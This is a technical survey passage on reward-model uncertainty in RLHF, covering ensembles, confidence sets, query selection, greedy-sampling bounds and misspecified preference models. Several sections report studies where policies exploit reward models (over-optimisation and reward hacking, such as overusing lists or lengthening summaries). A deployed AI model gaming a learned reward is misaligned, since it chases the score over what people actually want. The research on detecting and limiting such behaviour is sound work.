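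The default also has the odd effect of enlarging the reward correction when a developer weakens the KL penalty. For response C, with three wins in four, the normal approximation has m = 1.10 and s² = 1.33. At β = 1 the corrected reward is 0.43 and the implied tolerance is 0.67. At β = 0.1 they are −5.6 and 67. A developer who lowered β from 1 to 0.1 to let the policy move further would unintentionally make the correction ten times as large.

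With 300 wins in 400, the variance falls to 0.013. At β = 1 the correction is then 0.007, about 6% of a standard error, and the implied tolerance is also about 0.007. Wilks's tolerance for a single difference is 1.92, regardless of the number of comparisons. To keep the tolerance at 1.92, c would have to shrink in proportion to 1/√n as the data grow and differ between responses with different numbers of comparisons.

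## Several trained reward models as a stand-in for the set, 2023 to 2026

Most developers who worry about a wrong reward model train an ensemble rather than search the plausible set. An ensemble is several reward models trained on the same preference data, each from a different random start, and developers treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. All the models fit the data well, so they look like samples from the plausible set, and a cautious planner only has to compare a few scores for each response.

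However, training moves every ensemble member towards the best fit, while the least favourable reward function lies at the edge of the confidence set. An ensemble also has no stated tolerance for how far likelihood may fall below the maximum, so it does not define where that edge is.

### How far five models reach

Models trained from different random starts can agree even where data is scarce. When rewards are linear, the log-likelihood has a single peak, and training from any start ends at the same MLE. In the example with three responses, A beat B in 70 of 100 comparisons and C beat B in 3 of 4. All five models would put C 1.10 above B, and the planner would choose C, although four comparisons are weak support. Neural networks do learn different rewards from different starts, but how much they differ depends on the training procedure as well as on how much data supports each reward.

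Bootstrapping ties the spread among the models to the data. Each model is fitted to its own sample of the recorded comparisons, drawn with replacement, so some comparisons repeat and others are left out. Suppose we resample each pair's comparisons separately and fit five models. In about 78% of such ensembles, at least one model's sample has C winning no more than two of its four comparisons with B, so that model scores C no higher than B. Worst-case choice then gives A, as it does with the plausible set at ζ = 1.92. In the other 22%, all five models score C at least 1.10 above B, and worst-case choice gives C.

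In large samples, a bootstrapped estimate of one reward difference varies around the best fit by about one standard error. The lowest of five such estimates is on average 1.16 standard errors below the best fit, which corresponds to a tolerance ζ of 0.68. On average, the lowest estimate reaches the edge of the confidence set with about 25 models at ζ = 1.92, and with about 60,000 at ζ = 9.15, Wilks's value for ten parameters.

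Resampling also misses uncertainty when the data are unanimous. If C had won its only comparison, it would also win in every resample containing that comparison, but the plausible set at ζ = 1.92 would still include reward functions that score C 1.76 below B.

Some ensemble members may lie outside the confidence set, because small differences in average loss add up over a large dataset. Over 46,000 comparisons, two networks whose average losses differ by 0.005 differ by 230 in total log-likelihood. A developer could calculate how far each member's log-likelihood falls below the maximum and treat the largest gap as the ensemble's implied tolerance.

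### Five seeds and a simulated judge

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues ran the first study of ensembles as a protection against over-optimisation in language models. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the true reward, and they used it to label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They then trained ensembles of five smaller reward models, usually with 44 million parameters each. The five differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the data.

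Coste and colleagues scored each response by the mean of the five rewards, the lowest of the five, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. When the policy returned the best of up to 12,500 samples, all three rules performed about 30% better than the average single reward model with clean labels, and up to about 75% better with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the mean still led to over-optimisation, but the two more cautious rules did not.

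With PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). With a single reward model, preventing it required a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance. Under noisy labels, the variance between the five models grew about 2.5-fold when the policy was trained on their mean reward, but only by about 20% when it was trained with the variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean had evidently moved towards responses on which the models disagreed.

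Ensembles of four and five reward models performed about equally well, and better than ensembles of three. This plateau, and the good results of the plain mean with clean labels, suggest that much of the benefit comes from cancelling the errors of individual models. If the gains had come from reaching the edge of the plausible set, we might expect larger ensembles to keep helping.

### Models that agree on test data

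Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), which used human preference labels. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, conducting helpful dialogue, and writing summaries consistent with a news article. This gave them 25 reward models per size for each task.

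The models were almost equally accurate on held-out test data. On Reddit summaries, the 25 largest averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each scored 16 new responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time, both for Reddit summaries and for dialogue. Models that shared a reward model's pretraining also overrated its top-scoring responses more than other models did. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement.

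Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of five reward models with different pretraining to ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. On Reddit summaries with the largest models, best-of-n selection by mean reward beat the starting policy 90% of the time with different pretraining and 87.3% with different fine-tuning, compared with an average of 85.3% for single models. A larger reward model trained on the same kind of data scored these comparisons, so it may have shared some of the tested models' errors. Evaluation with a separate language model, PaLM 2, also favoured ensembles but showed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning.

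Taking the lowest of the five rewards generally worked less well than taking the mean, the median or the mean minus the standard deviation. The minimum also requires the models to share a zero point, because each model can add its own constant to all the rewards for a prompt. Suppose one model gives responses A and B rewards of 1 and 0, and another gives them 10 and 12. The minimum is then 1 for A and 0 for B, which ignores the second model's higher reward for B. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero. FREEHAND avoids the problem by subtracting the reference policy's value, and it takes one minimum for the whole policy instead of one for each response.

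### Errors that all the members share

Even the ensembles with different pretraining did not stop the policy from exploiting errors common to all their members. In the dialogue task, about half of the policy's responses became lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. When the reward measured consistency with a news article, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

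A reward function that neither rewards nor penalizes lists should fit the dialogue labels about as well, since lists were equally common in preferred and rejected responses. A full plausible set would probably include such a function, and a planner that searched the set could find it, but five ordinary training runs did not produce one. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

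Ensembles whose members were pretrained differently have one advantage over the ellipsoids in the last section, because disagreement between members also reflects differences in the pretrained features.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives one network three linear output layers. With a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model and a 6.7-billion-parameter simulated judge, this design reached about the same true reward as three separate models, after one epoch of training instead of three. Sharing one network makes ensembles practical for much larger reward models, but the three outputs depend on the same features and share any errors in them.

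*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) treats n reward models as independent draws from the distribution of possible training runs and optimises a policy against their average, with a KL penalty. It proves that as n grows, the policy's true reward approaches that of a policy optimised against the mean over all possible runs, with an error of order 1/√n. The ensemble therefore succeeds if that mean equals the true reward. Adding models reduces the effect of errors specific to individual runs, but not of errors the runs share. For example, if all runs tend to overrate lists, a larger ensemble only brings the policy closer to one that overuses lists.

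If rewards lie between −3 and 3, the constant in this bound can be as large as about 400 at λ = 1 and about 10²⁷ at λ = 0.1. The theorem concerns only the average, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not run experiments with ensembles.

### Distilling a policy from a family of rewards

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024) uses several reward models without running reinforcement learning against them. Under DPO, unanimous labels can drive differences in the policy's implied reward, β log(π/π_ref), towards infinity. Fisch and colleagues instead train the policy so that its implied reward differences match the finite differences given by an explicit reward model.

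To allow for errors in that model, they use a family of reward models and assume that at least one reasonably approximates people's preferences. The policy has to match some member of the family, and a penalty favours members whose best policies stay close to the reference policy.

The penalty follows from worst-case planning. If π_r is the best policy under a reward function r, its lead over the reference policy, after subtracting the KL penalty, is β × KL(π_ref, π_r). The least favourable reward function in the family is therefore the one whose best policy differs least from the reference. This argument holds only if the family contains all weighted averages of its members, and a handful of separate networks does not. In tests on Reddit summaries, Fisch and colleagues varied how often the preferred summary was the longer one and found that their method withstood these shifts better than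 DPO.

### Which comparison to ask for next

A learner that can still ask people questions can use the plausible set to choose which questions to ask. If every plausible reward function predicts the same answer to a comparison, the answer will rarely teach the learner much. A natural rule is to ask about the pair on which the predictions differ most.

This rule can waste questions on bad options. Suppose the three-response example also includes D and E, which each lost all ten comparisons with B. At ζ = 1.92 and with unbounded rewards, both score at least 1.55 below B under every plausible reward function, but D could be far better or far worse than E. The predictions therefore differ most for D against E, although comparing them can't change which response is best. It is better to first list the responses that are best under some plausible reward function, here A and C, and then ask people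 to compare those.

### Queries on simulated trajectories

Pace and colleagues develop this idea in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner has recorded trajectories without rewards and cannot act in the environment, but it can request comparisons. In the theory, it builds one likelihood region for the environment's dynamics and another for the reward. The reward region limits the average shortfall, and this limit shrinks as comparisons accumulate. The region is therefore equivalent to FREEHAND's set and has the same kind of unknown constant.

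The algorithm, Sim-OPRL, finds the best policy for each plausible reward function, using a pessimistic model of the dynamics. If the true reward is in the set, one of these candidate policies is the best for it in that model. Sim-OPRL then picks the two candidates whose trajectories produce the greatest average disagreement in predicted preferences, simulates one trajectory from each, and collects a preference between them. After the last comparison, it returns the policy with the highest worst-case value.

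Pace and colleagues prove an error bound that includes the curvature factor κ but no concentrability coefficient for the reward, because the questions focus on the relevant policies. One step of the proof looks doubtful. It takes a bound on the average error of each plausible reward function and applies it to the largest disagreement on each pair, averaged across pairs. Different reward functions can be far off on different pairs, so this second average can be much larger. In the earlier example with 100 prompts, the shared set allowed an average error of 0.24 but an error of about 2.3 on any single prompt.

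The code replaces each likelihood region with five bootstrapped models. It uses their average in place of the best fit, and the largest gap between any two of them as the measure of uncertainty. There are only five candidate policies, one for each reward model, so the best policy may not be among them. The final policy maximises the average reward minus penalties for uncertainty about rewards and dynamics. Pace and colleagues set the strengths of these penalties by hand, because the values that the theory requires cannot be calculated.

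All preference labels in the tests came from the true reward functions of simulated tasks. The table gives the number of comparisons, averaged over six runs, that each method needed to come within 20 points of the best score on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Random recorded pairs | Most uncertain recorded pairs | Sim-OPRL | Access to the environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star MDP | 32 | 30 | 4 | 4 |
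| Gridworld | 105 | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four-room maze | 92 | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| Running robot | 108 | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis treatment | not reached | 642 | 225 | 75 |

The largest relative gain is on Star MDP, a five-state problem whose recorded trajectories all pass through a harmful state. Comparing them with each other shows little about how harmful that state is, but a simulated trajectory can avoid the state. The sepsis result is more persuasive, since that simulator has 1,440 patient states and the learner started with 10,000 recorded episodes. On the running robot with randomly collected data and a limit of 30 comparisons, Sim-OPRL scored 49 and the most-uncertain-pair rule scored 47, a difference well within the margin of error.

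### OPRIDE

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, also look for comparisons that would help identify the best policy, but choose them from recorded trajectories. The set in their theory contains the reward functions whose differences on the queried pairs are close to those of the MLE, measured by a sum of squared distances rather than by likelihood. Like the ellipsoid of Zhu and colleagues, it gives all comparisons equal weight.

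Under the theorem, the limit on this sum can also shrink as the number of queries grows, which would make the set lose its coverage. If A beats B 70% of the time, the true reward's sum averages about 4.8 whether people compare the pair a hundred times or a million. The formula would make more sense as a limit on the average rather than the sum.

In the code, OPRIDE trains several bootstrapped reward models that share all but their last layer, and a value function for each, which estimates the total future reward from a given state. OPRIDE then asks about the pair of recorded 50-step segments for which two value functions differ most on how much better one segment is than the other. This can select questions with predictable answers. If one model scores segment A 5 points above segment B and another scores it 10 points above, the gap between them is large, but both predict that A wins more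 than 99% of the time. Sim-OPRL measures disagreement in predicted preferences, so it would avoid such a question.

OPRIDE averages the reward models to train its final policy. To keep that policy cautious, it gives less weight to future rewards where the value estimates vary most, by lowering the discount factor there.

Every method in the main tests had ten queries per task. On ten robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, OPRIDE averaged 65.3. The best baseline, an information-based method from 2021 called IDRL, averaged 57.0, and a method that queries where reward models disagree averaged 30.4. On six maze tasks, the three methods averaged 56.8, 52.8 and 27.1, and OPRIDE's lead over IDRL was within the reported variation.

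An ablation on seven Meta-World tasks tests the choice of questions more directly, because every variant uses the same discount rule. The average scores were 58 for random questions, 57 for questions on which the reward models disagree, and 83 for OPRIDE's questions. Choosing questions by disagreement was no better on average than choosing them at random. About two thirds of OPRIDE's gain over random questions came from two of the seven tasks.

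Yang and colleagues also trained policies with every reward set to zero, since offline methods can do well by staying close to good recorded behaviour. On the object-pushing task, the zero-reward policy scored 57.5 and OPRIDE scored 59.1, while the method that queries where reward models disagree scored 10.6. Ten comparisons seem to have added little on that task, and training on a badly learned reward gave a worse result than training on zero rewards. The comparisons clearly helped on the sweeping task, where OPRIDE scored 78.5 and the zero-reward policy scored 29.0.

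### A theorem about one method and tests of another

Theory and code differ most in *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. Its theorem assumes FREEHAND's plausible set and worst-case step. The method Tu and colleagues ran, DTR, trains three small reward networks, normalises the rewards from each, and averages them, without using a tolerance or taking a minimum. In an appendix, they acknowledge the difference and explain that the confidence set is hard to construct with neural networks. They add that most earlier methods did not guarantee pessimism about rewards either.

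Normalising also discards the scale that the Bradley-Terry model gives to rewards. When A has beaten B in 70 of 100 comparisons, stretching the reward difference from its best-fitting value of 0.85 to 2 lowers the log-likelihood by 11.6. The stretched reward function still ranks A above B, but a plausible set with a small tolerance would exclude it.

DTR uses imitation to limit the policy's ability to join pieces of different trajectories into a new one whose estimated reward is high only because a reward model overrates one step. Early in training, the policy mostly learns to reproduce recorded trajectories, conditioned on their estimated total reward. Training then gradually gives more weight to actions with high estimated value.

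The tests used 2,000 comparisons per task, labelled by crowdworkers. On nine simulated locomotion tasks, DTR averaged 82.9, compared with 78.3 for the best baseline. Without the ensemble normalisation, DTR still scored 80.3. These results support combining imitation with learned values, but the tests did not measure how well planning against the plausible set would work.

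## The 2025 result that the best-fitting reward can be enough

Most practical methods drop the plausible set because it takes too much computation. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical reason for doing without it in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. They prove that when the objective includes a KL penalty, a policy optimised against the maximum-likelihood reward alone learns at the same rate as earlier methods that used optimism or pessimism. They call this greedy sampling. It is greedy because it uses the fitted reward without adjusting for uncertainty, but the policy it produces is still random.

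### How the penalty limits the damage

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a policy's value includes a KL penalty of strength β, as in VPO. Let η = 1/β, so a large η means a weak penalty. This η is not the earlier Lagrangian multiplier. As before, the best policy for a reward function r multiplies each reference probability by e^(ηr) and divides by Z so the probabilities add up to one.

Both e^(ηr) and Z, its average under the reference policy, lie between 1 and e^η. Every policy of this form therefore gives each response between e^(−η) and e^η times its reference probability, even if r is badly wrong. If the reference policy also generated the comparisons, a response that the new policy often produces can't be very rare in the data.

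In the running example, A beat B in 70 of 100 comparisons and C beat B in 3 of 4. Suppose the reference policy gives A 48% of the time, B 50% and C 2%, matching how often each appears in the data. The best-fitting reward ranks C first, and its greedy policy is as follows.

| η | β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 67% | 30% | 3% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 87% | 1% | 12% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 67% | 0% | 33% |
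| 20 | 0.05 | 14% | 0% | 86% |

If C is really worse than B by 1, the greedy policy loses 0.04 in penalised value at η = 1 and 1.7 at η = 20.

With the penalty, a small error in the rewards also shifts the policy's probabilities only slightly, whereas without it the error can change which response the policy picks. Wu and colleagues bound the resulting loss by η times the average squared error in reward differences. The squared error falls like 1/n for n comparisons, so halving the loss takes about twice as many comparisons instead of four times as many. Pessimistic methods also reach this faster rate when the objective includes the penalty.

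### The bounds under the Bradley-Terry model

The offline theorem assumes realizability, rewards between 0 and 1, a finite class R of reward functions, and a single decision per prompt. With probability at least 1 − δ, the greedy policy is within ε of the best penalised value if

n ≥ 6η e^(2η+1) × C × ln(|R|/δ) / ε.

The coefficient C is the largest factor by which any pair of responses is more likely under the reference policy than in the data. It is 1 if the reference policy generated the data. The earlier likelihood argument showed that every reward in the plausible set predicts choices well. The proof uses the same kind of argument but applies it only to the MLE, whose shortfall from the maximum likelihood is zero.

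The table gives the number of comparisons required for 1,000 reward functions, δ = 0.05, C = 1 and ε = 0.05. It also gives the most someone could lose by keeping the reference policy.

| η | e^η | Largest loss of the reference policy | Comparisons required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.12 | 24,000 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.34 | 3.9 million |
| 5 | 148 | 0.48 | 360 million |
| 20 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 0.80 | 1.5 × 10²² |

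These numbers need two corrections. The proof uses the slope of the logistic curve to convert errors in choice probabilities to errors in rewards. It should use the square of the slope, which makes the constant nearly four times larger. The factor e^(2η) can also be reduced to e^η, because the argument only needs to relate one of the two responses in each pair to the reference policy. Even with the smaller exponent, η = 20 requires more than 10¹³ comparisons.

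In the online version, the learner draws one response from its current policy and one from the reference policy, asks a person to compare them, and refits the MLE. Regret is the total loss over T rounds. Wu and colleagues bound it by

4η e^(2η+1) × d × ln(|R|T/δ).

Here d is the eluder dimension, which measures how often reward functions that agreed on all earlier pairs can disagree on a new one. For fixed η and d, regret grows logarithmically with T, as it does for optimistic methods.

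### What the simulations test

The Bradley-Terry simulation has six fixed actions and a linear reward on five-dimensional contexts. At η = 1, Wu and colleagues compared greedy sampling with optimistic versions that add an uncertainty bonus weighted by 0.3 or 0.5. Over five repeats, the regret curves had similar shapes, but greedy sampling had slightly higher regret. Greedy sampling also converged at η = 2 and 3.

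These tests support the theorem where it is already strongest. None of them uses a weak penalty or compares greedy learning with pessimism on fixed data. The simulated rewards may also fall outside the assumed range. The contexts, actions and weights all have entries drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, so the average reward would be about 3.1 unless the rewards were rescaled.

### Whether the exponential factor is real

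Wu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the exponential dependence on η is fundamental. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) shows that the learning problem itself doesn't require it, at least when the learner observes rewards directly. The paper proves that the regret of any method choosing among K options must grow at least like ηK log(T/(η²K)) under a strong penalty and, up to a logarithmic factor, like √(KT) under a weak one. An optimistic method matches both bounds up to logarithmic factors, with no exponential factor.

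*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di et al., 2026) gives nearly matching upper and lower bounds for fixed data. With S prompts and A responses to each, a pessimistic method loses about ηSAC*/n under a strong penalty and √(SAC*/n) under a weak one. C* is the largest factor by which the best penalised policy raises the probability of any response. It never exceeds e^η, but it can be far smaller. If the reference policy already gives the best response to each prompt half the time, C* is at most 2, even at η = 20, and the pessimistic bound is much smaller than the greedy one. If the best response is extremely rare under the reference policy, C* can be close to e^η, and pessimism doesn't avoid the exponential factor.

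*When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) improves the online greedy bound to order η e^(2η) log T × log(|R|T/δ) by removing the eluder dimension. The probabilities that any two greedy policies give a response differ by at most a factor of e^(2η), so data from every earlier round help to evaluate the current policy. The optimistic bound has d in place of e^(2η) log T. With T = 5,000 rounds and d = 1,000, and ignoring constants, the greedy bound is smaller when η is below about 2.4.

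Wang and colleagues also compared greedy sampling with the optimistic method, which the 2025 paper does not do, though they again used observed rewards. They varied η from 0.5 to 2,000 in a problem with three contexts, three actions and five candidate reward functions, and averaged the results over ten runs of 5,000 rounds each. Greedy sampling had much lower regret at small and moderate η, while the optimistic method had lower regret at large η. Explicit exploration can therefore waste effort when the penalty is strong.

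In tasks with several steps, the gap between the bounds widens. Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, analyse one method with and without pessimism. Both versions reach the 1/ε rate, but the bound without pessimism includes the factor e^(ηH(H+1)) for H steps, which is about 10¹³ with five steps and η = 1. Lowering η to about 1/H², which strengthens the KL penalty, controls the factor. But Hao and colleagues point out that a strong enough penalty makes the task trivial because the reference policy is already good enough. Special structure can also help. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) proves sharp guarantees for two-player zero-sum games with a KL penalty, using ordinary least squares and no pessimism.

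All these comparisons are between upper bounds, which could be loose. Liu (2026) proves in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* that the greedy method can fail. In the example, one common action succeeds three quarters of the time, and a large number of rare actions each succeed half the time. The reference policy generated the data, so each rare action appears about once or not at all. Many of them succeed on their only trial, so the greedy method estimates their success rate at 100%. Under a weak penalty, it puts at least half its probability on these actions and loses at least 9% of the largest achievable reward. The pessimistic method's loss goes to zero as the amount of data grows.

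Liu's proof requires β to be at most about 1/35 of that largest reward, and nearly as many rare actions as there are trials. It therefore shows that the greedy method can fail under a weak penalty, but not that its loss must be exponential in η. A language model also produces many responses that appear only once, but a reward model can learn about them from similar responses, which the method in this example cannot do. Liu leaves open whether pessimism is ever needed under a strong penalty. In the paper's simulation at β = 8H, where H is the effective number of steps, the greedy method lost less than both pessimistic ones.

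### Why the earlier counterexample still stands

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's four-option example, in which one unlucky label misleads the MLE however large the dataset, has no KL penalty. Adding one doesn't by itself reconcile the example with the greedy theorem. With β = 1, a uniform reference policy and a weight vector of length at most 2, the greedy policy still loses about 0.60 in penalised value in large samples when the single comparison between options 2 and 3 goes the wrong way. Keeping the reference policy would lose only 0.12.

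The theorem excludes this case because the coefficient C is infinite when the reference policy can produce option 4 but the data never contain it. If the reference policy had generated the data, further comparisons of options 2 and 3 would correct the error. The greedy guarantee therefore needs both a penalty and data that cover the reference policy. Developers who train on comparisons collected from other models can't assume that their data provide this coverage.

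### Penalised value and reward

The greedy bounds apply to regret calculated from a value that includes the penalty. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) converts a greedy bound from the 2025 paper into a bound on ordinary regret. The conversion adds a term proportional to T/η. A weaker penalty reduces this term but increases the exponential factor.

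Suppose the reference policy gives the best response 1% of the time. A policy that always gives it has a KL divergence of ln 100 ≈ 4.6 from the reference, so the best penalised policy is guaranteed to earn within 4.6β of the highest reward. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.1, β must be about 0.022, which makes η about 46 and e^η about 10²⁰. Developers who use the penalty only to prevent over-optimisation must account for this conversion from penalised reward to reward alone, but those who see the penalty as part of the goal can ignore it.

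### Identifying the best response

In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, Kang (2026) argues that the greedy bounds understate how well greedy methods work, because they require the learner to recover a whole distribution over responses, when often we only need to know which response is best. Kang instead measures the reward lost by giving the response that the fitted reward ranks highest. When the compared responses come from the reference policy, this loss shrinks exponentially with the number of comparisons. In the online setting, the total loss stays below a fixed limit however many rounds there are.

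A case with two options shows why ranking is easier than estimating rewards. If people prefer A 70% of the time, the MLE fails to put A first in 15% of datasets with ten comparisons, but in only about one in 45,000 datasets with a hundred. The same increase in data reduces the typical error in the estimated reward difference only about threefold.

The theorem assumes that under every reward function in the class, the best response to almost every prompt beats all the others by at least a fixed margin. This excludes near-ties, which make ranking hard. The constants can also be very large. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the closest reward function that picks a worse response has an average log-likelihood only 0.01 below that of the true reward function, the offline bound falls by a factor of e with about every 9 million comparisons. The online bound again depends exponentially on η and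 can grow like e^(8η).

Kang's simulations reuse the six-action set-up. In the online test, with 50 runs at each of η = 1, 2 and 3, the loss was close to zero well before round 100. Offline, over 200 datasets of up to 1,000 comparisons, an exponential curve fitted the average loss better than a 1/n curve, with an R² of 0.875 against 0.656 on a log scale. Kang selected a problem in which the best action led by at least 0.27 in every context, and acknowledges that the fitted class doesn't satisfy the margin assumption. The results show that greedy methods learn quickly when the best action has a clear lead, but the simulations didn't test problems where the lead is small.

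### When the set still adds something

Pessimism seems redundant when the reference policy generated the comparisons, η times the range of rewards is at most about 2 or 3, and the only output needed is a policy. The MLE then gives most of the benefit with much less computation. The greedy theorem and the coverage guarantee both assume realizability, so that assumption doesn't favour either method.

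When the penalty is weaker, the case for using the confidence set is strongest if good responses are common in the data and a few rare responses look better by luck. In the running example at η = 20, the greedy policy gives C 86% of the time based on four comparisons. A cautious planner with ζ = 1.92 would mostly give A.

If good responses are rare in the data, a pessimistic method cannot find them, and Ji and colleagues' lower bounds show that no other method can reliably find them without more data. The set can still show which comparisons to collect. At ζ = 1.92, the plausible probability of beating B ranges from 61% to 78% for A and from 28% to 98% for C. The best-fitting values, 70% for A and 75% for C, do not show that the probability for C is much less certain.

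## When people do not choose as the model assumes

Realizability fails when no single reward function, combined with the choice model, gives the true probability of every label. This can happen when people disagree with one another or when someone has cyclic preferences. Fang and colleagues note that n options have n(n − 1)/2 preference probabilities, but the Bradley-Terry model has only n − 1 free reward differences to match them. With ten options, the model has nine differences to match 45 probabilities.

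Suppose people prefer the first option of a pair with probability p, and a reward function predicts q. The expected log-likelihood of one label is then a constant that depends only on p, minus the Kullback-Leibler divergence

KL(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

As data accumulate, the maximum likelihood estimate approaches the reward function whose predicted choice probabilities diverge least, on average, from people's actual ones. If another reward function's average divergence is larger by g, its log-likelihood is about gn below the maximum after n comparisons. A confidence set whose tolerance is fixed, or grows like log n, eventually excludes it. The set therefore shrinks onto the closest reward function, even if that function is seriously wrong.

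### Two groups that disagree

Two equal groups of people compare A, B and C, and each person follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. In the first group, everyone has a reward of 4 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. The second group has the same rewards except that A's is −4. People in the first group therefore choose A over B 98% of the time, while those in the second do so 2% of the time. Both groups choose C over B 73% of the time.

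In the pooled data, A beats B 50% of the time, C beats B 73% of the time and C beats A 52% of the time. No reward function reproduces these three figures, because an even split between A and B implies that they have equal rewards, and C would then have to beat both equally often. Replacing the logistic curve with another strictly increasing curve would not change this.

If people compare the three pairs equally often, the best fit puts A's reward 0.29 above B's and C's 0.66 above B's. It predicts that people choose A over B 57% of the time, C over B 66% and C over A 59%. The table gives the plausible ranges when the labels come out in their expected proportions and ζ = 3.00, Wilks's value for two unknown differences.

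| Comparisons of each pair | A's lead over B | C's lead over B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.12 to 0.70 | 0.25 to 1.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 to 0.42 | 0.53 to 0.79 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 to 0.33 | 0.62 to 0.70 |

After about 200 comparisons of each pair, every reward function in the set ranks A above B, even though the two groups are the same size and the average of their rewards is the same for A and B. The set excludes both groups' own reward functions after two comparisons of each pair. It excludes the average of the two functions, which gives C a reward 1 higher than A or B, after about 45 comparisons of each pair.

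A cautious planner choosing among all three picks C, which also has the highest average reward. If C is unavailable and B is the reference, then with 10,000 comparisons of each pair the planner picks A, whose worst-case lead over B is 0.25. Half the people are then 4 units worse off than they would be with B, but nothing in the set indicates that anyone dislikes A.

We cannot recover the groups from the pooled labels here. Each group has two reward differences, so even if we know the groups are equal in size, there are four unknowns and only three observed proportions. According to Fang and colleagues, a 2022 result shows that a mixture of two Bradley-Terry groups can be recovered, apart from exceptional cases, when there are at least five options and people compare every pair. Preference data for language models rarely come close to including every pair, so developers would need to record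 who gave each label.

### Which pairs people compare

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the average divergence weights each pair by how often it appears in the data. If some reward function fits all the pairs exactly, the weights don't affect the limit. Otherwise, most of the fit's errors fall on pairs that people seldom compare. The two groups above can produce very different rewards depending on which comparisons a developer requests.

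| Pairs compared, equally often | A's fitted lead over B | C's fitted lead over B |
|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | 0 | 1 |
| A–B and A–C | 0 | 0.08 |
| A–C and B–C | 0.92 | 1 |
| All three | 0.29 | 0.66 |

In each of the first three rows, the fit matches the recorded proportions perfectly, so no check of the model against those data would reveal a problem. With cyclic preferences, even the option the model ranks best can depend on which comparisons are left out. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time, the model ranks A best when the comparisons of A with C are missing, and B best when those of A with B are missing.

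Kim, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning*, give an example in which people never make a mistake. Everyone prefers option 3 to option 2 and option 2 to option 1. The weights must sum to zero, and the weight vector can have a length of at most 1. If comparisons of options 1 and 2 outnumber those of 2 and 3 by more than about 40 to 1, and nobody compares 1 with 3, the MLE ranks option 2 first. This happens because the bound limits how far apart the rewards can be, and most of that distance goes between options 1 and 2, the pair compared most often. Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic method also chooses option 2, because option 3 has less data and therefore a larger penalty.

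Pukdee and colleagues tested their theorem on simulated comparisons of 16 items. They generated labels from a Bradley-Terry model, and then from altered probabilities that no reward function could reproduce but that had the same closest reward function. With 131,072 comparisons, the estimated rewards typically differed from that closest function by 0.10 for the original labels and 0.07 for the altered ones. The average error in predicted choice probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the original labels and 6.6 for the altered ones. The reward estimates were similarly precise in both cases, so a precise estimate does not show that the model is right.

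They also give a condition under which the Bradley-Terry model holds. If the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt come from two independent sources, some reward function reproduces all the preference probabilities. That reward is the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the first source and its probability under the second. A developer can meet this condition by using one model to write good answers and another to write bad ones. However, the resulting reward describes the difference between the two sources and needn't reflect anyone's judgement. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley-Terry model may fail when a preferred response is an edited version of the rejected one.

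### Annotators who differ in reliability

A developer who knows something about the annotators can include their differences in the model. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, assume that everyone shares one reward function but responds to it differently:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( s(x) × [r(A) − r(B)] ).

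Here x holds known facts about the annotator, such as age or education, and the scale s(x) measures reliability. A scale of 1 gives the usual model, a scale of 0 means the annotator chooses at random, and a negative scale means the annotator tends to prefer the worse response. The reward and the scale are both weighted sums of known features. Liu and colleagues fit them in alternating steps and derive confidence intervals that allow for uncertainty in both.

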